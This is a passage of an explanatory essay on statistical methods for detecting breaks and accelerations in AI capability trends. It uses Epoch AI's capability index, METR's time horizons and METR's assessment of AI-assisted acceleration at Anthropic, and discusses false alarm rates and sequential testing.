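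Confidence intervals for the break date are often too narrow. For Hansen's growth equation, Bai's standard method gives a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, while a method by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller gives one from 1981 to 2011. Casini and Perron report that Bai's intervals contain the true date too rarely when breaks are small. Elliott and Müller's intervals contain it most reliably but can cover the entire series. Hansen advises calculating both intervals.

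### The 2024 acceleration in the ECI

The best-known break in AI capabilities dates from 2024. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a record on the ECI between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two lines that had to meet at the break, so the slope could change but the level could not jump. Of 5,000 candidate dates, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared error. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after.

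Ho and colleagues had already found an April 2024 break in an earlier version of the same data. They counted a break as an acceleration only if the slope at least doubled, and this one rose by a factor of 1.95. It therefore missed the threshold, even though their rule was lax enough to give false alarms in 38% of simulated series without a break. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the same April 2024 bend a "striking structural break". All three analyses use essentially the same scores, so they count as one piece of evidence.

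That evidence is moderate. Epoch AI reports that two segments beat one line by 5.2 points on AIC and 3.4 on BIC, and derives a Bayes factor of 5.7. From its published scores one can calculate the other tests:

- The squared error falls from 237 to 138, so F is 10.0 and p is 0.007 for a date fixed beforehand.
- A limit of the kind Davies derived, applied to Epoch AI's whole range of candidate dates, raises p to about 0.04.
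- AICc still prefers the bend, but by only 1.6 points.
- With the same kind of prior as in the ten-point example, the Bayes factor averaged over all the candidate dates is roughly 2.

Epoch AI also drew 2,000 new data sets at random from its own points. The two-segment model scored better on AIC in 90% of them and on BIC in about 80%, so the bend does not depend on one or two points. But this test cannot estimate how often a straight trend would produce such a bend by chance, because data sets drawn from a series that bends will usually bend too. To estimate that, an analyst would have to generate the artificial series around a single straight line, as in the bootstrap described above.

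#### How much depends on the early models

All these figures assume that the errors are equally large throughout, but three early models, DeepMind's Gopher and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, account for about three quarters of the squared error that remains after fitting the bend. The 90% interval for Gopher's score runs from 82 to 110. Casini and Perron warn that a change in the size of the errors can severely distort a test for a change in the trend, and Epoch AI itself advises caution with scores from before 2023.

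Epoch AI says that its conclusions do not change substantially without the pre-2023 models. A refit without those models confirms that progress sped up, but it no longer gives the old rate of 8 points a year. That estimate came largely from four models released within 97 days, between December 2021 and March 2022. Without the pre-2023 models, the only information about the old trend is GPT-4's score and the long wait for a better model.

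The 12 records from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 onwards lie close to one line, which rises by 16 points a year. Extended backwards, that line puts the best model of March 2023 at about 112, but GPT-4 scored 125.8. The trend must therefore have changed, unless GPT-4's score is much too high. Any break date between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus fits equally well, because a line through one early point can always be tilted to meet the later line. GPT-4's score and the 12 later records therefore support an acceleration more strongly than the full series does, but provide almost no information about the old rate or the month it ended.

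### Why the estimated dates disagree

Analysts have dated the acceleration to different months, even when they used the same series.

| Data | Method | Best date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Epoch AI, two segments | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 (90% interval) |
| METR's time horizons | Epoch AI, two segments | October 2024 | not given |
| METR's time horizons | Online reanalysis, dropping 20% of points at random | late April 2024 (2024.31) | January 2023 to May 2024 (2023.00 to 2024.36, 5th to 95th percentile) |

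The six months between Epoch AI's two dates may be noise. Moving the bend in the ECI to the start of October 2024 raises the squared error by 17%, and an approximate test of that date gives a p-value of about 0.16. Moving the bend in METR's series to April 2024 raises the squared error by about a fifth, with a similar p-value, so neither series rules out the other's date. The accelerations also differ in size, about 85% in the ECI and 40% in METR's series, but the percentages are on different scales.

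The two dates for METR's data depend partly on which points are included. Epoch AI's table of time horizons gives its version of GPT-3.5 a release date of September 2023, six months after GPT-4, so it is not a record model. The ECI table on the same page dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022. With that date, GPT-3.5 would be a record model in the horizon series too, and a bend in April 2024 would fit only about 8% worse than the best date.

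The online reanalysis removed a random fifth of the record models thousands of times and found the best break date each time. The range of these dates understates the real uncertainty, because each run kept four fifths of the models. For a well-behaved estimate, the standard error is about twice the standard deviation across runs. Break dates are not well behaved, as the lopsided results show. Half of the estimates fall between February and early May 2024, but a long tail reaches back to the start of 2023. Few models set records in that earlier period, so moving the break across it barely changes the fit.

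### Whether reasoning models caused the acceleration

Reasoning models seem not to have caused a break in April 2024, because OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, on 12 September. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* and Ho and colleagues both point out that the estimated break came several months before this release. Two models that set records in May 2024, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, were not reasoning models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3, five points above the record of early April, but its 90% interval extends from 125.2 to 134.0, so it may have been no better than that earlier record.

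The date of the ECI's bend is too uncertain to support this objection. Moving the bend to the release of o1-preview raises the squared error from 138 to 159, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.19. Epoch AI's interval for the date ends in August 2024, just before that release, but its method gives the early models as much weight as the later, better-measured ones.

The shape of the fitted curve can also make the date too early. Suppose progress in September 2024 both jumped by J points and sped up by D points a year. The new line, extended backwards, meets the old one J/D years before the jump, so a method that forces the two lines to meet will tend to put the bend near that earlier date. With Epoch AI's slopes, D is about 7 points a year, so a jump of only 3 points would move the bend back by five months, from September to April. Such a jump is plausible because Epoch AI's *Have AI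 Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compares eight kinds of curve, finds both a one-off jump and a faster trend among reasoning models.

Even a precisely dated break in one series would not identify its cause. Epoch AI notes that, over the same few months, developers let models use more computing power when answering, relied more on reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. A benchmark that rewards only some of these changes could help separate their effects. One possible example is WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break could easily have gone undetected.

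### Whether the ECI and METR's series corroborate each other

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* treats METR's data as independent confirmation of the break in the ECI. The value of a second series depends on whether its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose each series had a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of a break, and an analyst began with odds of 4 to 1 against one. If the errors are independent, the factors multiply to 32 and the odds become 8 to 1 in favour. If the second series repeats the errors of the first, the odds are only 1.4 to 1 in favour.

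Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This is weak evidence either way, because any two series that rise steadily will be strongly correlated. The relevant test is whether the score and the time horizon depart from their trends at the same time and for the same reason.

In Epoch AI's tables, only GPT-4, o1, o3 and GPT-5 set records on both the ECI and METR's measure, so a few lucky scores are unlikely to explain both breaks. GPT-4 is an important exception because it largely determines the ECI's old trend and is one of only four METR records from before the summer of 2024.

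Agreement between the series guards best against errors that affect only one of them. For example, the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two-minute and 30-minute tasks distorts METR's scale but not the ECI's. The record horizon stayed within that stretch from GPT-4 until October 2024, so correcting for the distortion would reduce the measured progress before then and leave later progress largely unchanged. An acceleration in spring 2024 would then look weaker, and one in autumn, which better fits the arrival of reasoning models, would look stronger.

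Comparing the two series cannot reveal a bias they share. Epoch AI observes that the measures showing an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. If developers improved those skills faster than others, both series would correctly show an acceleration in them but overstate the acceleration in AI capabilities as a whole. Their agreement is good evidence that models began to improve faster at checkable technical work in 2024, which matters for risks such as automated hacking. It is much weaker evidence about abilities such as manipulation, where success is harder to check.

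## Telling a one-off jump from a lasting acceleration

Knowing when a trend broke does not reveal what kind of break occurred. Epoch AI's fit for 2024, for example, allowed a change in slope but not a jump. An analyst who wants the data to decide can give the regression a term for each:

score = a + b × t + J × after + D × after × (t − T)

Here t is the release date in years and T is the break date. The variable "after" is 0 for models released before T and 1 for later ones. The old trend is a + b × t, J is the size of the jump in points, and D is the change in the rate of progress in points per year. A model released s years after the break should therefore score J + D × s points above the old trend.

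### Why the two terms trade off

Shortly after a break, the time since the break, s, is nearly the same for every new model. The scores then give a good estimate of the total gain over the old trend, J + D × s, but a poor estimate of how much comes from the jump, J, and how much from the change in rate, D. For example, if the old rate is 15 points a year, a model released 0.4 years after the break would score 6 points above the old trend whether models jumped by 6 points and continued at the old rate or the rate doubled to 30 without a jump.

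| Years after the break | Points gained with the jump | Points gained at the doubled rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 10.5 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 15 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 21 | 30 | −9 |

Between 0.3 and 0.5 years after the break, the difference never exceeds 1.5 points, which is about the typical error in a single ECI score. After a year it is 9 points, which is nearly two doublings of the time horizon by the rough conversion given earlier.

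The next table shows how little an analyst can learn from the first few models. It assumes that each score has an independent error of 1.5 points and that the analyst knows the old trend and the break date exactly.

| Models released, in years after the break | Standard error of the average gap | Standard error of J | Standard error of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.9 points | 4.3 points | 10.6 points a year |
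| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.75 points | 1.7 points | 2.8 points a year |

With three models, the analyst can be confident that progress is about 6 points ahead of the old trend, but a slope change of 15 points a year is less than one and a half standard errors from zero. The errors in the jump J and the slope change D have a correlation of −0.98, so when the estimated jump is too large, the estimated slope change is almost certainly too small. Adding one model at the end of the first year cuts the error in D to about a quarter of its size. The analyst would need more than 40 models released between 0.3 and 0.5 years after the break to match that.

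A model released within days of the break would also help, because a jump would put it 6 points above the old trend, while a slope change would leave it almost on the trend. But this works only if the analyst knows when the break happened. If the rate instead rose to 25 points a year about ten weeks before the supposed date of the jump, the scores from a jump and from a slope change would stay within 3 points of each other from 0.1 to 0.7 years after that date.

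A temporary acceleration eventually looks like a jump. If the rate doubles from 15 to 30 points a year for 0.4 years and then returns to 15, models end up 6 points above the old trend and stay there. *METR Time Horizons*, an online forecast, suggests that something similar happened to METR's 80% time horizons. They seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rose quickly while developers expanded reinforcement learning, and returned to the earlier slope after o3.

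Recalculating the average rate since the break as new models come out is a useful check. After the one-off 6-point jump, that average is 1.8 times the old rate at six months, 1.4 times at one year and 1.2 times at two years. If the rate has instead doubled, the ratio stays at 2.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study compared curves by how well they predicted the performance of models not yet included in the fit. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. The last two used the same kind of S-curve as the ECI, but with a separate difficulty and slope for each question.

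The eight curves were a single straight line, a line that could bend once, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that steepen continuously. The steepest of these five, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

Epoch AI tested the curves with expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, predicted all the later ones, then added one model to the fit and repeated. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. Epoch AI had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors on models released in the six months after each window.

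On the first three measures, the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions whether it used every record model or only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The conclusions also held after it converted the data to daily values, which prevents a period with many releases from looking like a period of fast progress.

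The separate lines amount to the regression above, except that J and D apply to a type of model instead of a period, so there is no need to search for a break date. Non-reasoning models released after the first reasoning models also give some indication of how the old trend continued. However, the old trend is uncertain, because a large part of the difference between the two slopes on the ECI depends on GPT-4.

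The separate lines also had an advantage over the other curves because they used a model's type as well as its date to predict its score. An analyst in June 2024 would not have known that type was about to matter.

#### What the study leaves undecided

None of the eight curves Epoch AI tested combined a jump with an unchanged slope, so the evidence that reasoning models also improve faster comes from the fitted slopes, not from a direct comparison with a jump-only curve.

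Several curves that steepen continuously predicted nearly as well as the separate lines. To see which curves were close to the best, Epoch AI removed one observation at a time and ranked the curves again. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 or fewer AI models, beating the winner once is enough, so the rule excludes few serious rivals. Epoch AI calls the technique approximate, not a formal test, and concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

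Curves that fit the past equally well can give very different forecasts. Suppose the rate of progress rises steadily from 10 to 20 points a year over two years. The best straight line through those two years rises by 15 points a year and stays within 1.7 points of the curve. If both continue for another year, they end up 9 points apart.

Predictions six months ahead barely separate such curves. A line that rises by 15 points a year and one that rises by 20 are only 2.5 points apart after six months. Predictions further ahead would separate them better, but a short series has few models to test them on.

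The study also leaves open how general the acceleration is, because WeirdML V2 shows none and the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The trend in record scores across all developers can steepen even if no developer speeds up. Suppose company A gains 10 points a year, and company B starts 10 points behind but gains 20. B takes the lead after a year, and the record then rises twice as fast, although neither company has changed its pace.

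Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in AI companies' revenue. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total increased.

Following one company's models avoids this problem. METR did so in an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026, after working with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR's summary lists data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, as well as benchmark scores for internal models. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints the summary in German. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter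 writer thezvi, quotes the English text at length and reports that METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which uses benchmarks Anthropic chose. Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier fitted a line to the scores of eight of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a rate of about 13.6 points a year. If that was the old rate, the new one is about 26 points a year (interval 20 to 38).

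METR's overall judgement is more cautious than the calculated interval. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. A judgement like this can account for problems that the interval leaves out, such as an unrepresentative choice of benchmarks.

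METR's staff disagreed about the estimate, which represents the view of most of those who worked on the project. METR considers a marked acceleration surprising in principle, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who reach a conclusion they did not expect are less likely to be reading their expectations into ambiguous data, though outsiders cannot see most of what persuaded them.

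### A single jump at Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored about 5.8 AECI points above the line through the eight earlier models, or roughly five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about 1.0 point above the same line, which is within the margin of error. Something particular to Mythos Preview, such as an unusually good base model, may therefore have caused the jump. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it is weak evidence about how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.

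A single jump of this size can look like a much faster rate. Suppose Anthropic's models gained a steady 13.6 points a year, plus one 5.8-point jump halfway through the twelve months from October 2025. A separate line fitted to evenly spaced models from those twelve months would rise by 22.3 points a year, 1.6 times the old rate. If the new line had to meet the earlier trend line in October 2025, the ratio would still be about 1.5.

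The public models alone are therefore consistent with one jump and no lasting acceleration. thezvi always doubted this reading but calls it valid for the public data, and argues that Anthropic's internal models rule it out.

### What the unreleased models add

METR had data on three recent models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists their codenames and when they finished training as Model 2 (July), Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet launched.

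If the April jump had been the only change, adding later models should have lowered the ratio of the new slope to the old one. In the example of the 5.8-point jump, a separate line fitted to models up to July would rise 1.76 times as fast as the old trend, and one fitted to models up to October would rise only 1.64 times as fast. The published estimate instead rose from 1.7 to 1.9. This is some evidence for a lasting acceleration, but the two estimates share most of their data and differ little compared with METR's interval.

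The later models are valuable mainly because more time had passed. Starting from Mythos Preview's score in April, the old rate would add about 3.4 points by July and 6.8 by October, while the faster rate would add 6.5 and 12.9. The difference grows from about 3 points in July to 6 by October, which is four times the 1.5-point error assumed earlier.

Model 2 by itself provides little support for the faster rate. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic described Model 2 in its August 2026 risk report as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Its AECI score was only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5's, about a month of progress. thezvi suspects that this understates the model's capabilities, because Anthropic meant it for internal use and may not have trained it in a full range of general skills.

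Most of the evidence against a single jump therefore probably comes from Models 3 and 4. If they share a base model, any luck in how that model turned out affects both scores, so two high scores would be little stronger evidence than one. The scores could also reflect a second jump. However, a 6-point jump every six months would add 12 points a year to the old rate of 13.6, making it about 1.9 times as fast, which is an acceleration for anyone preparing safeguards.

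Analysts also need to date unreleased models by the same event as older models. Suppose an analyst plots public models by release date, four months after training ends, but plots internal models by the end of training. If scores rise 13.6 points a year, the internal models would appear 4.5 points above the trend even if progress had not sped up. The analyst can avoid this by using the end of training for every model.

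### The choice of baseline

A ratio of 1.9 can mean that recent progress is unusually fast or that earlier progress was unusually slow. One reason METR gives for why it may have overestimated the acceleration is that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If a more typical earlier rate were 17 points a year, a new rate of 26 would be only 1.5 times as fast.

Random error in the old rate is a smaller problem. With eight models evenly spaced over two years and an error of 1.5 points in each score, the standard error of the old rate is about 0.8 points a year, or 6% of that rate. More models from the same years would reduce this error but could not show whether those years were typical.

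The choice of baseline period matters more for some questions than for others. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. A safety team that needs to know how soon the next 10 points will arrive doesn't need a baseline, because the current rate of 26 points a year puts them under five months away. But the claim that AI has sped up research does need one, because it compares the current rate with what the rate would have been without AI.

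### Tasks that are easy to check

The AECI relies on well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks, whose goals are harder to define. The AECI may therefore overstate overall progress, as may the measures in Epoch AI's study.

The index could also err in the other direction, since METR notes that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Model 2 may be an example, as thezvi points to a much larger improvement over Mythos Preview on a test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. METR adds that it may have underweighted signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

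These possible errors do not cancel out, because they concern different things. A model could improve twice as fast as before at programming, even faster at assisting Anthropic's researchers, and no faster at judging whether a vague plan is sensible.

### Redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, which was originally about 100 pages long. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted material. They do, and METR concedes that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

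Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to speed up too, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

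This argument is reasonable for hiding training methods but much weaker for hiding the dates and scores of internal models, which outsiders need for the regression and which reveal little about how Anthropic built them. thezvi describes a chart with separate points for the internal models, so outsiders can at least examine the shape of the AECI trend. The redactions are a bigger obstacle to checking the claims about what caused the acceleration and whether anything will soon slow it down.

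Even the full evidence might not settle those claims. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which treats a sustained doubling of progress as a threshold. Anthropic's analysis would not be independent, but it could show whether a different method gives a similar rate. On the day of the main assessment, METR also published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes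 METR's view that the public version of that report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The cause of an acceleration affects how long it is likely to last. A better training recipe may raise scores once, after which they improve at the old rate. If AI tools make researchers faster, the benefit continues for as long as they use the tools, and it may grow as the tools improve.

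METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration and estimates that about 80% of it comes from the use of AI, though Infobae reports that this figure is very uncertain. If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, so AI may have sustained an acceleration that it did not start.

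The most dramatic evidence, which is also the weakest, comes from informal polls on Slack. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Mythos 5. METR gave these estimates very little weight because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

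In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey on similar grounds in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its earlier research on how badly people judge such effects.

Even an accurate figure of 12 would not imply 12 times as much progress. Suppose AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at half of the job and leaves the other half unchanged. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of the original time, so the researcher works only 1.8 times as fast. Progress speeds up by even less if researchers have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

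Counting code avoids relying on employees' impressions but requires other assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI-written code is twice as long for the same function, eight times as much code represents four times as much work. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

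These measures all suggest a large effect on individual work, but they cannot show how much of that effect carries over into better models. METR's estimate therefore also relies on internal evidence that Anthropic redacted. Interviewees told METR that AI currently speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

METR also looked for limits that might end the acceleration. It found no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detailed information, and METR has little confidence in its current view.

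## How often short series give false alarms or miss real breaks

Any method for finding trend breaks makes two kinds of errors. Its false alarm rate is the share of unbroken series in which it reports a break, and its power is the share of real breaks of a given size that it detects. An analyst can estimate both before any scores arrive.

### How precisely a few points fix a slope

If each score has an independent error with the same standard deviation, called the noise below, the standard error of a fitted slope is the noise divided by the square root of a sum. That sum adds up the squared distances of the release dates from their average. For five equally spaced models the distances are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 spacings, and their squares add up to 10. For n models the sum is n(n² − 1)/12 squared spacings, so

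standard error = noise / (spacing × √(n(n² − 1)/12))

With noise of 1.5 ECI points and one record model per quarter, a slope fitted to five models has a standard error of 1.5 / (0.25 × √10), or 1.9 points a year. To test for a slope change, the analyst subtracts the slope of five earlier models from the slope of five later ones. The variances of the two slopes add, so the difference has a standard error of 2.7 points a year.

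A rise from 15 to 30 points a year is then 5.6 standard errors, so a test would rarely miss it. A rise from 15 to 19.5 is only 1.7 standard errors. The table gives the approximate power of a test for acceleration only, with a false alarm rate of about 5%.

| New rate (old rate 15) | Noise and break date known | Noise estimated, date known | Noise estimated, date searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 (1.3 times) | 51% | 44% | 16% |
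| 22.5 (1.5 times) | 87% | 79% | 43% |
| 30 (2 times) | over 99% | over 99% | 97% |

The last column applies the Bonferroni correction for five candidate dates and counts only detections at the true date, so it slightly understates the power.

Ten models can therefore reveal a doubling in the rate of progress, but usually not a 1.3-fold acceleration. The smaller change still matters because after two years it puts models 9 points ahead of the old trend, or about seven months of progress at the old rate. Small accelerations that do pass the test also look larger than they are. When the analyst has searched for the break date, the measured rates before and after it must differ by more than about 8.4 points a year, so a true 1.3-fold acceleration normally passes only if noise makes it look at least 1.6-fold.

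Extending the period improves precision more than adding models within it.

| Models | Period covered | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 year | 1.90 |
| 9 | 1 year | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2 years | 0.95 |
| 9 | 2 years | 0.77 |

An analyst would need about 28 models released within one year to estimate a trend's slope as precisely as with five models spread over two years. The models' errors would also have to be independent, and the errors of variants of one base model are not. If the analyst waits for a longer series instead, the trend may bend again and the more dangerous models will arrive in the meantime.

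The noise of 1.5 points includes only the error in the index. Models also scatter around the trend because some training runs turn out better than others. If the total noise is 3 points, every standard error doubles, and even a doubling of the rate is a change of only 2.8 standard errors.

### A simulation of the Rosetta Stone method

Ho and colleagues used artificial data to estimate how often the method they applied to the April 2024 break gives false alarms and how often it misses real breaks. They simulated a series of models whose capability rose in a straight line until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then rose several times as fast. Benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. In their example settings, 600 models came out over ten years, and each took a random quarter of the 30 benchmarks. The researchers kept only scores between 5% and 95%. The random errors in capability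 had a standard deviation of 0.05 on the paper's scale, or about 1.2 ECI points.

They then estimated capabilities from the scores alone, as they would with real data. They fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models' estimated capabilities, placing the bend at the date that gave the best fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend, divided by the slope before it, exceeded a set threshold.

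With moderate noise and all models accelerating, this method detected a doubling in speed within two to three months. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, with a fourfold speed-up detected only slightly sooner than a doubling.

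The same method reported accelerations in 38% of the artificial series that had none. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation, and call it fairly ad hoc. Epoch AI's plain-language summary of the paper gives the detection time but leaves out the false alarm rate. A fast detection time means little without that rate, because a method that always reported a break would detect every real one immediately.

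Part of the problem is that a fixed threshold for the ratio doesn't account for its uncertainty. Suppose the old rate is 15 points a year, and an analyst fits a separate line to three new models released a month apart. With noise of 1.5 points, the new slope has a standard error of 12.7 points a year. Even if the true rate hasn't changed, the estimated slope will reach 30, double the old rate, in 12% of cases, and searching over several possible break dates raises that share.

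With five quarterly models, the standard error falls to 1.9 and an unchanged trend almost never appears to double. But a true doubling still reaches the threshold only half the time at any one check, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. With the same five models, a threshold of 1.5 would catch nearly all true doublings and produce hardly any false alarms.

Detection would also take longer at the real frontier than in the simulation. The simulated models all lie close to the trend, so the method has many near-record models to work with, whereas only about two new records actually appear every three months.

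On the real scores, the slope rose from 0.352 units a year to 0.689, a ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold. A later slope only 0.015 units steeper, or about 0.4 ECI points a year, would have changed the result, and that difference is smaller than any standard error in the table above. When Ho and colleagues included the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio dropped to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024. Missing the threshold so narrowly is not evidence against an acceleration, and a ratio of 2.05 would have been hardly better evidence for one than 1.95 is.

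### How much an alarm should change the odds

The chance that an alarm is correct depends on how common real breaks are. Suppose 200 of 1,000 series (20%) contain a break, and the method detects 90% of those breaks, or 180. At a false alarm rate of 38%, the 800 series without a break produce another 304 alarms. Only 180 of the 484 alarms, or 37%, are correct.

| False alarm rate | Chance of a break after an alarm | Chance of a break after no alarm |
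|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 2.6% |
| 14% | 62% | 2.8% |
| 38% | 37% | 3.9% |
| 54% | 29% | 5.2% |

With these figures, an alarm raises the chance of a break from 20% to 37%, while the absence of one lowers it to about 4%. A method with many false alarms can still give useful reassurance when it raises no alarm, provided its power really is 90%. If the power were 40%, the absence of an alarm would lower the chance of a break only from 20% to 19%.

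### Testing again after each release

A safety team will repeat its test for a break whenever a new model comes out, and each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the team knows the old trend and tests at the 5% level whether models lie above or below it on average. If nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty, and it keeps rising as long as the testing continues. These figures would be higher if each test used entirely new data.

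Ho and colleagues suggest borrowing better methods from the statistics of sequential testing. One simple tool, which engineers developed for monitoring factory production, is the cumulative-sum chart. After each model the analyst calculates

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + gap − 0.5)

The gap is the model's distance above the old trend, in standard deviations of the noise. Subtracting 0.5 each time keeps small random gaps from accumulating. The analyst raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit such as 4. The next table shows the sum for quarterly models under the earlier assumptions, with no random error except the single lucky score.

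| Quarters after the change | One lucky model, 3 standard deviations high | Rate rises from 15 to 19.5 | Rate rises from 15 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 6.5 (alarm) |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | |
| 4 | 1.0 | 5.5 (alarm) | |

The lucky model causes no alarm, because later models on the old trend bring the sum back down. A doubling causes an alarm after six months, and even the 1.3-fold acceleration causes one after a year. If the trend doesn't change, false alarms come about once every 340 models on average, so a team with a few new models a year could use a lower limit. But the chart cannot distinguish a level jump from a slope change, since a lasting jump of 6 points would also cause an alarm at the second model.

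The chart's main weakness for AI is that it treats the old trend as known. If the analyst's estimate of the old rate is 1 point a year too low, the gaps grow steadily and the sum passes the limit of 4 at the tenth quarterly model, even without a break. An error of that size is quite possible with eight earlier models. The analyst can allow for it by simulating many unbroken series, re-estimating the old trend in each, and choosing a limit that gives an acceptable false alarm rate.

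Sequential tests control the total false alarm rate. An analyst who plans exactly five tests can keep the overall rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each. If the number of tests is unknown, the analyst can keep a running likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the scores are under a specified break than under the old trend. If there is no break, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the analyst checks it.

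Suppose the specified break is a doubling of the rate from 15 to 30 points a year, starting on a known date. A model released three months later should then score 3.75 points, or 2.5 standard deviations, above the old trend. If it does, the likelihood ratio of the break to the old trend is about 23. If it scores on the old trend, the ratio is 1/23. But the ratio compares only those two possibilities. A one-off jump, or a base model that happened to turn out well, could produce the same score, so a high ratio shows that the old trend fits badly but doesn't establish that the rate has doubled.

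None of these guarantees holds if the team changes the rules after seeing the scores. The team must decide beforehand which measure and models to use, which years form the baseline, which break dates to consider, and what result counts as an alarm. It must also decide how to handle revisions of the index, because a revision can create a break in data the team has already tested.

### Watching many measures together

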